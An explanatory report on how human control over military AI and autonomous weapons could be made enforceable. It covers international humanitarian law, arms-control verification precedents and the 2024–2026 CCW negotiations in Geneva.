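# Enforceable oversight of military AI: human control, verification, transparency and responsibility

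## Autonomy in weapons and the law that already applies

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and applies force to targets without intervention by a human operator. Some of these weapons are decades old and mechanically simple, while newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise what their sensors pick up. Armed forces also use AI software that proposes targets to people, which raises many of the same questions even though it does not fire weapons itself. States broadly agree that people should stay in control of the use of force, but they disagree about what that control consists of, how outsiders could check it, and who should be held responsible when it fails.

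These weapons, which diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), have no agreed definition, according to *What are LAWS?*, an introduction by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The wording above is close to a text that the chair of the expert talks in Geneva proposed in June 2026. The United States uses a similar definition that expressly includes weapons working under an operator's supervision, so a gun that a sailor can switch off mid-attack still counts. The definition does not require AI. A land mine meets it because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets off the explosion, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

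### The steps of an attack

Suppose an air force wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar on a truck that moves between hiding places outside a town. The attackers first have to find it, using a drone's camera, a satellite or a radio receiver to detect an object that might be the radar. They then identify the object by confirming that it is the radar and not a similar truck. They select it over other possible targets. Someone with authority decides whether to strike, weighing the law as well as the target's military value. The force engages the target, and afterwards its staff assess what they hit and whether to strike again.

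In practice, NATO divides the work more finely, as Sari (2026) describes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. For targets that turn up at short notice, the sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess, where "fix" means pinning down the position and "exploit" means gathering intelligence from the result. For targets known beforehand, NATO staff work through a series of filters. The alliance's governing council decides which sets of targets they may consider. Analysts then build a file on each candidate, reviewers test the intelligence and check whether the object is a lawful target, and commanders rank those that remain. The attacking crew must still make a "positive identification", confirming that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Selection in this sense is spread over many people and several stages, and Sari argues that a machine could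 in principle take over each task.

### What each kind of system takes over

The table follows the radar truck through the six steps with three kinds of system. It shows typical arrangements, and real systems vary.

| Step | Remotely operated weapon | Decision-support system, with a separate weapon | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator searches through the weapon's camera | Software scans imagery and signals | Onboard sensors search an assigned area |
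| Identify | Operator recognises the radar | Software labels the object; an analyst checks | Software matches sensor data to a stored target profile |
| Select | Operator or commander picks it | Software proposes or ranks it; a person picks | The match singles out the object |
| Decide | Commander approves this strike | Commander approves this strike | Commander has approved a type of target, an area and a period before activation |
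| Engage | Operator gives the command | Crew or operator fires | The system fires; a supervisor may be able to stop it |
| Assess | Operator watches the result | Analysts, perhaps with software | Onboard sensors or people, depending on the system |

People make all the judgements when a weapon is remotely operated. The weapon may steer itself or stay locked on to a target the operator has already chosen, but the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous because of either function. Its weak point is the radio link. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* notes that one military attraction of autonomy is that a weapon can keep searching for targets and attacking them where communications are cut.

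A decision-support system works earlier in the process, helping to find, identify and rank possible targets. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense program, applies image-recognition software to drone video and satellite pictures and marks objects for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly compares telephone, image and location data before it generates an alert, checking for instance whether a flagged phone number is at a given address. Both belong in this class because, as Sari explains, at least one human decision separates the output from any use of force. Sari notes that some automated processes inform a decision that remains open, while others may reduce the operator's role to confirmation.

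The Phalanx gun is the standard example of an autonomous weapon. The US Navy has used it since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Once the crew activates it, the gun searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. These functions cover nearly every row of the table. But people still choose to activate the gun, mostly where no civilians are present and against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles.

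Loitering munitions are harder to classify. They are small uncrewed aircraft with built-in warheads that circle over an area until a target appears, then fly into the target. Either an operator on the ground or the munition's own sensors may locate the target, as UNODA explains, so the same type of aircraft can be a remotely operated weapon or an autonomous one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that a munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Israel's Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, homes in on radar emissions and could attack the truck in the example without any AI in the modern sense.

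The phrase "the machine selects the target" is therefore ambiguous. On a narrow reading, selection is only the moment when the software matches an object to its profile, which the machine does alone. On a wider reading, it also includes the human choice of which type of object to look for, so no existing weapon selects targets entirely by itself. Sari argues that definitions should be based less on verbs like "select" and more on how the operator and the system divide the work. That seems right for oversight, because an inspector could ask how the work is divided.

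### Reported use in 2025 and 2026

Most autonomous weapons in service are still defensive or aimed at plainly military objects. The ICRC's 2026 paper describes their usual targets as missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Most operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. Mines are the main exception to these limits. The ICRC sees the limits loosening as armed forces bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets and settings.

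Using public data from 2019 to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet and Turkey's Kargu loitering munitions and Project Maven among the AI-enabled systems already deployed. Russia has used the Lancet widely in Ukraine, reportedly with AI-based autonomous targeting. By March 2026 armed forces had used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. "Semi-autonomous" usually means that an operator has selected the target or group of targets. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed their call for a binding agreement in response to growing battlefield use, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Such reports show that the weapons are in use but seldom that a particular strike was autonomous, because a munition that can strike with or without autonomy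 leaves much the same wreckage either way.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no general treaty on autonomous weapons, but its rules on attacks apply whatever technology is used. The main written source of these rules is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the central duties also bind states as customary law.

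*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The radar qualifies by its nature. An ordinary truck that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front qualifies only while they are using it. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike such trucks could easily hit similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

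*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There may be no civilian harm to weigh if the radar truck is in an empty field, but the same strike for the same advantage may be unlawful if the truck is beside an apartment block. The test concerns the harm the attacker could foresee, including indirect harm such as the effects of damaging a power supply. Whether the actual harm turns out to be greater or less than expected does not determine whether the attack was lawful.

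*Precaution* is the duty to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to avoid, or at least reduce, harm to them. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. Attackers must check the target, choose suitable weapons, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. If the commander has two loitering munitions and an operator can call off only one of them in flight, the ICRC holds that the duty may in some circumstances require choosing that one.

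Autonomy makes all three duties harder to meet because a person who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, where or when, and the legal answers depend on those facts. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess every possible strike before activation, across the whole area and period of operation, and must allow for foreseeable changes. This is manageable only if the user keeps the targets, area and duration within strict limits. It is harder still when the targets are people, because a sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise a rifle to fire.

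Sari disagrees about the timing, arguing that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object the weapon is about to engage, so nobody can fully meet it at activation, when that person or object is still unknown. If this is correct, either a person must keep checking after launch or the software must do part of the check. The disagreement matters far more for a munition that spends an hour above a town than for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea.

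### Whom the law binds

On either view, the duties belong to people and to the parties they fight for. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires several precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a program cannot be one of them. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* states that the obligation to comply with the law falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself. States have accepted this principle. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) records that in 2019 a UN expert group on these weapons adopted eleven guiding principles, including that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

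Any one strike involves an operator, a commander, a state and a developer. The operator runs or supervises the weapon. The commander sets the limits of the mission and approves the attack or the activation. The state buys the weapon, trains its users and must ensure that its forces respect IHL. If it is a party to Additional Protocol I, it must also review the lawfulness of new weapons. The developer, often a private company, builds the sensors and software, usually long before any war in which the weapon is used, and so shapes what the operator can see and stop.

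The ICRC, a neutral humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict, campaigns for new binding rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. They set up the expert group in 2016, but in November 2026 they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

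### Control, transparency, verification and accountability

People in the debate often use these four words interchangeably, but they mean different things. Suppose a loitering munition sent after the radar truck hits a bus, and the defence ministry responds that an operator was supervising the flight.

Control depends on what the operator could do at the time, whatever the rules required. An operator had control if they saw the bus on a clear picture, understood that the munition was diving at it and had a working command to call it off, even if they didn't use the command. A frozen screen would have left them without control.

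Transparency means disclosing information to some audience. The ministry might publish its rule on supervision, release part of the video or brief a committee of parliament in private. The audience can test the ministry's statement only if the material is complete and the audience can check it.

Verification means using evidence beyond the ministry's word to establish whether the operator was actually supervising. Investigators would want the engagement record, the stored data on what the operator saw, what commands were sent, who gave them and when. They could examine it in secret and publish only their finding, so strong verification is possible even with little transparency.

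Accountability begins when someone has to explain the strike to a body, such as a court martial, that can judge it and impose a consequence. Even if an inquiry proves that the operator's screen had frozen and that the commander knew of the fault, nobody has been held accountable unless such a body takes up the case.

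## What makes a human-control rule enforceable

A human-control rule is any requirement, binding or not, that people keep a stated degree of control or judgement over the use of force. Many such rules exist already, and most of them rely on the goodwill of the states that made them. A state has reason to keep a rule even when breaking it would be convenient if others are likely to notice the breach and can respond to it. That takes five things:

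1. A testable standard. Two examiners with the same facts should usually reach the same answer. They could check whether an operator was able to call off a munition until ten seconds before impact, but they could argue for years over whether the operator exercised "appropriate judgement".
2. A named duty-holder, so that every breach belongs to somebody.
3. Evidence open to someone other than the duty-holder.
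4. A body that decides whether there was a breach, and that the accused party cannot block.
5. A consequence, which might be anything from lost voting rights to compensation or prison.

A gap in one of these weakens the rest. In the case of the munition that hit a bus, if the defence ministry alone holds the engagement record, a court can judge only the ministry's account, even if the rule is exact. If outsiders can read the record but the rule requires only appropriate judgement, the ministry can argue that a glance at the screen was appropriate.

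### Chemical weapons, landmines and blinding lasers

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 member states, comes closest to meeting all five conditions. It bans toxic chemicals that a state holds for hostile purposes. Inspectors cannot observe a state's purpose, so the convention also lists dangerous chemicals and sets quantities above which a state must declare the plants that handle them. The treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends its own inspectors to declared sites. They watched member states destroy every declared stockpile, and the United States finished destroying the last one in 2023.

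OPCW members can vote when they fail to agree. In 2020 the organisation's investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights over Russia's objections. This was a mild penalty, but harsher ones go through the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

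The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty sets an equally clear standard but has much weaker verification. Its members may not use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines. They report on their own compliance every year, and there are no routine inspections. They may vote to send a fact-finding mission to a member under suspicion, but they have never done so. Campaigners fill part of the gap with a yearly monitoring report, which they can write because mines stay in the ground and cause recognisable injuries, whereas an autonomous strike leaves no such evidence. Most members have kept the treaty, but in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving, as the treaty allows.

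The ban on blinding lasers is a poor guide to what an unsupervised rule on autonomous weapons would achieve. A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors, no reporting system of its own and no tribunal, yet no army seems to have made such lasers a regular weapon. The reasons probably have little to do with the text. A laser that blinds soldiers adds little for an army that can already shoot them, and states banned it before any force had come to rely on it. Autonomous weapons differ on both counts, because armed forces want them and some already have them.

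### How often states build in oversight

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. The agreements come from a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, which the team worked on during a two-day event for about sixty specialists and students in April 2026. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states declare. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, parties can raise concerns but have no binding procedure for settling them. The lowest level has no oversight at all and is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements.

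The trend in verification is also discouraging. Wan and colleagues count seventeen new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the treaty that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures are rough and come from two days' work. A heading in the article refers to 40% of regulated weapons, but the team counted agreements, so a nineteenth-century pact counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The team also seems to have applied the top level more loosely than they defined it. The article's examples of the great age of inspection include the SALT agreements, which Washington and Moscow checked with their own satellites rather than through an independent body. Still, arms agreements with no oversight are clearly common, and a treaty on autonomous weapons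 could easily become one.

A second team from the same event tried to measure how intrusive verification is. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

- the number of checking mechanisms
- the depth of inspectors' access
- the inspectors' independence
- whether inspections start automatically
- provisions on satellites and other national means of watching
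- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access carried the most weight in the scores. START I, a US–Soviet nuclear treaty, scored highest, at 58.69, and New START scored 56.84. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, though there were many exceptions.

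The decimals are false precision, since the team chose the weights itself and built a tool that lets readers change them. But the broad pattern doesn't depend on the decimals. The strictest regimes were mostly agreements between two rivals with equal incentive and ability to demand access from each other, while multilateral treaties had weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. Only some of the CCW's parties build advanced autonomous weapons, so its members lack that symmetry.

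### What governments have promised so far

The most detailed national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase can hardly be tested, but the directive also contains a more exact requirement. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input.

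New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised guns that defend ships and bases against incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior officials' review for urgent military need, but the legal review is still required.

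The directive names the specific offices that hold duties under it. Enforcement stays almost entirely inside the department, which holds the evidence, judges compliance and can rewrite the rule. Congress is a partial exception, because it has required the department to notify it of changes to the directive and to report yearly on the autonomous weapons it approves. The reviewers may soon have more work, because the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*).

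In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. They promise to conduct legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, use development methods that their own staff can audit, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no complaints procedure, so a government that ignores it risks only damage to its reputation.

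The leading powers have promised even less on nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is clear who bears the duty, but the two governments did not define control, and a president who launches on the advice of faulty warning software has still made the decision. Neither government offered the other any means of checking. Checking would be harder than counting missiles, because the systems that advise a president are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

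### Drafting in Geneva, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording left open whether the result would become a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and revised it after successive rounds of talks, so it became known as the rolling text.

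In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, 66 of them CCW parties by the count of Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty. But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) made consensus on any part conditional on consensus on the whole. Any state could therefore reopen any paragraph in the last week of a three-year process, when others had most to lose from a collapse.

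The last week of talks ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026) that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington made formal approaches to at least six governments, and both the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post account, based on three sources and on documents, of about fifteen hours of changes behind closed doors. The US and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers. According to those sources, the group gave in to the two delegations and dropped wording that required systems to be predictable and reliable, a duty to take ethical considerations into account, and a requirement that people verify targets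 identified by AI before striking them.

Public statements support most of this. The following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Brazil regretted the loss of reliability, predictability and traceability. Cuba added explainability and ethics. Austria blamed last-minute changes from "a few delegations" without naming them, so the claim that the United States and Russia were responsible depends on the press reports.

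It is unclear when the missing terms were removed. Brazil told the meeting that they had appeared in all earlier versions, but Reaching Critical Will reported that participants at a consultation in January 2026 were already complaining that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had gone. Perhaps the chair restored it and the group then deleted it again. Either way, most speakers wanted the requirement, but the group dropped it because agreement had to be unanimous.

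### The September 2026 report and Turkey's reservations

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch called it a monumental result, and it does contain things that states had been unable to agree on for a decade. It includes an agreed description of these weapons, confirmation that IHL applies to them, and paragraphs on control and human judgement, risk reduction and accountability.

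The description matters for enforcement. According to a surviving United Nations transcript, the chair said before the group adopted it that he read it as covering what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered definitions based on a system's design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. Under a purpose test, a maker could call a munition remotely operated and treat its autonomous mode as a spare feature. A capability test prevents this, at least on paper, but enforcing it still requires someone to find out what the software can do.

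At the same session Turkey set out its terms for joining the consensus. It said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" in the text binds each state only as far as its existing obligations go. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading it would conduct legal reviews only as its own obligations require. It denied that the references to control and human judgement set a new standard or call for constant direct control. It also rejected any reading that would require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

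Turkey's statement doesn't bind other states, but its reading of the legal effect is well supported, since the group itself recommended the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The point about source code goes further, because it would keep outside inspectors from seeing the material that determines how a weapon behaves. Inspectors might not need that material if they had good records of what the weapon did, but the group had just dropped the term "traceability", which came closest to requiring such records.

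Judged against the five conditions, the report provides part of a standard and places the main duties on states. The chair's summary of its contents mentions no inspectorate, complaints procedure or penalty. France, however, said the report includes "verification measures". France also listed unresolved issues, including reviews of modified systems, the technical side of testing, and how accountability would work in practice.

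### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what the expert group should do next. The CCW is a framework with five protocols, each on a category of weapon, and treaty supporters wanted a sixth. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued in informal meetings. Stanciuc reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

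The table shows how the draft mandate changed. It draws on three articles by Løvold (2026): *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the final wording agrees with other reports.

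| Date in 2026 | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Mid-October | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama propose 25 days of negotiation in 2027, ending in a draft protocol |
| 23 October | The Peruvian committee chair proposes a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation a year |
| 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
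| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Overnight | The "framework protocol" becomes a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| 21 November, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

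Delegates accepted the last version, and the expert group now has two years to draft an instrument by consensus. It will report in 2028. States will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished, according to JURIST. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward.

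Most states supported binding rules throughout the talks. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) put the number at about 100. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 at mid-conference, including states that were only open to negotiating. The campaign's larger figure of 130, which Edwards (2026) quotes in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, must include countries outside the CCW, since it exceeds the convention's total membership. By the campaign's count, only about a dozen states oppose a treaty, but they include the United States, Russia and Israel. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

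### The case for and against a binding text

The United States and Russia both argue that IHL already governs these weapons. At the September preparatory meeting, the US delegation asked for more detailed work on how the existing rules apply, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. India warned against stigmatising a technology and noted that states face different security situations.

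The legal premise is sound but limited, and a new treaty could easily repeat existing duties to no effect. But existing law doesn't give outsiders a routine way to see the evidence, and Russia's proposal would let each state set its own standard and judge its own compliance. The American idea of exchanging national practice is more useful because it could show which controls armed forces find workable, and a later standard could build on them. On its own, though, the exchange would let other states learn a ministry's policy but not whether its crews followed it.

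Treaty supporters reply that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way. Austria made this argument in September, and New Zealand added that a binding instrument would set common obligations and improve compliance. ThePrint quoted In den Bosch on a further concern, that IHL may leave gaps in accountability because it does not bind machines. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

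Singapore's delegate raised the hardest objection for this camp, arguing that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable weapons refused to join. Supporters have said less about a second problem, which is that a treaty can be legally binding without being enforceable, as the blinding-laser protocol shows. The seven-state proposal set out no specific prohibitions, let alone a way to check them. Even if Russia and the United States had accepted the word "negotiate", the result could still have been a binding treaty with no inspectors.

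### A treaty outside the consensus rule

Løvold concludes that states serious about regulation must now look outside the CCW. The Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions were both negotiated that way. The cluster munitions process began in 2007, when a group of states lost patience with vetoes. As Wan and colleagues describe it, those states agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and brought in civil society. By their count, 111 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty nevertheless made using cluster munitions more damaging to a state's reputation, which is plausible but hard to measure. The prospect of that damage evidently did not stop Russia and Ukraine, which have both used the weapons since.

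Many states would rather not move the talks outside the CCW. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September that doing so would deepen divisions. South Korea and India object to parallel sets of rules, and even Brazil considers the CCW the best path, provided it doesn't take too long.

In a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, without a veto, willing states could require one another to keep engagement records, let a treaty body examine them, and decide disputed cases by vote. The CCW seems least likely to produce these measures. Such a treaty would bind few of the largest military powers at first, but it would show whether these checks can work without exposing military secrets, which sceptics reasonably doubt. A treaty that only made the September elements binding would give up the major powers' participation for very little enforcement. Even a stronger treaty could lose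 members that felt threatened enough to want the weapon back, as the Mine Ban Treaty lost five of Russia's neighbours.

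## What human control has to mean before it can be required

The expert group has until 2028 to draft an instrument, and nearly every delegation accepts that it should mention human control in some form. The competing phrases differ mainly in what people must control and when. A person might have to control the weapon itself, each attack, or only the attack's effects. Control might have to last until impact, or only until a commander has set the limits and activated the weapon.

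### Four competing phrases

Campaigners prefer the term *meaningful human control*. The British campaign group Article 36 has called for such control "over individual attacks", but Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, note that others use the term differently. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) uses it to mean that human perception and judgement inform the decision to use lethal force in each instance. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the expert group on 2 September 2026 that the concept has two core components. Users must understand well enough how the system works, and they must sufficiently limit its operation and effects. The word "meaningful" rules out human involvement that is only a formality, but an examiner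 still has to decide how much control is enough. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* concludes that the idea still needs to be translated into concrete requirements.

The GGE on LAWS draft, as it stood on 18 December 2025, used the phrase *context-appropriate human judgement and control*. The qualifier lets the amount and timing of control vary with the situation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that earlier that year In den Bosch had asked delegations whether IHL always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. A variable standard makes sense for weapons as different as a ship's gun and a munition over a town, but it is hard to enforce if the state using the weapon also judges the context.

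The September 2026 report has *control and human judgement* instead. Delegates spent much of an afternoon on the reversal. Israel argued that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested continuous human control over a system in operation, according to the United Nations transcript for 1 September. It said people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also supported the change, because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may need. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human, and Bangladesh worried that indirect control would become remote or procedural.

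The new word order does little harm to enforcement. A software limit on where a weapon may fly is easier to inspect than an operator's attention. But a person must still choose the limit and answer for it, or "control" could describe a machine that supervises itself.

The US phrase, *appropriate levels of human judgment*, does not mention control. In *Human-Machine Interaction*, a 2018 working paper for the expert group, the United States argued that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and that judgement and control are different things. It gave the example of an operator who controls every function of a weapon but approves its proposed strikes by reflex. This operator exercises almost no judgement, yet a rule that required only control would allow this. It is just as serious a failure if a commander thinks carefully before launch but cannot stop the weapon when a bus appears,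 so a sound rule must require both judgement and control.

### The objection that "control" is not a legal term

American delegates have also objected that IHL regulates attacks and contains no general duty to control a weapon. In September 2026 they raised a similar objection to a duty to understand weapons, telling the group that "no such norm exists under IHL". They wanted any such duty tied to distinction, proportionality and precaution.

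The ICRC accepts part of this. It told the group that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but that people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. It derives this from existing rules that require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I supports the ICRC's reading because it prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts that customary law bans indiscriminate attacks.

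Even the word "control" has a precedent in the 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines, which bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The American objection is therefore fair against a vague new duty of control, but weak against a precise duty to limit effects. The 1907 rule is also testable, because anyone who captured a mine could time how long it stayed dangerous.

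### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account of human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, which apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations around a weapon.

The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons for and against acting, including moral ones. Suppose a commander wants to destroy the radar truck only while no civilians are near it. If a school bus parks alongside, either the weapon must hold fire or a supervisor must notice and stop it in time. A weapon that would strike anyway fails the condition even if no bus comes, because tracking concerns what the system would have done if one had.

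Examiners could test this by staging the scene with and without the bus. But they would first need to know whose reasons count, because a weapon that carries out a commander's unlawful wishes tracks that commander's reasons well. A legal rule would have to specify the reasons that IHL recognises, such as the presence of civilians or a soldier's surrender.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for its effects. Suppose the engineers know that a sensor confuses lorries with radar trucks in heavy rain but don't know that troops will use it in the rainy season, and the troops don't know about the fault. Then nobody has the understanding that tracing requires. To meet the condition, the maker must document the weapon's limits, the army must train its users on them,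 and the design must be simple enough for a trained person to predict the weapon's behaviour accurately. An examiner can test what an operator knows, but not whether the operator had it in mind during an attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no threshold for either condition. Their account would be hard to adopt in a treaty as it stands, but drafters could use it to check whether a proposed measure would achieve anything worthwhile.

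### What counts as the system

A duty to control a system also depends on what counts as part of the system. In July 2024 the chair's draft described a weapon that "can select and engage a target without further intervention by a human operator". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this wording. The December 2025 version referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report now covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

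Sari criticises this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!. Functional integration meant that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser, and because a sensor in a network may find a target today and merely confirm one tomorrow, it may not always be clear in advance which combination of components is the weapon. Sari adds that the word "capable" could cover equipment that only might contribute to an attack, and states might then have to legally review ordinary sensors.

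In den Bosch replied to such doubts that the new formula means the same as the old one and avoids terms that delegations understand differently. This defence is weak because the ordinary meaning of the words has changed. A better defence, which Sari partly concedes, is that a broad definition can be useful. Under a narrow one, a state could put the targeting software in a separate box and call what remains an ordinary launcher. But with a broad definition, an inspector no longer has a fixed object to inspect, unless the state must declare which components it intends to connect.

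Before the group adopted the report, the chair also put on record what "a specific group of targets" in paragraph 25 means. According to the United Nations transcript, it is a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the machine picks the objects does not qualify, and a system that works from such a category still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

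### The control measures, one by one

The December draft lists measures by which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. Delegates disagreed in the last week about how binding such a list is. Canada denied that the measures were existing or cumulative obligations, while the ICRC called them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, though the details vary. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" make safeguards optional. The ICRC also pointed out that "can" requires only that a user be able to impose a limit. A munition with a timer would therefore meet the requirement even if nobody set the timer.

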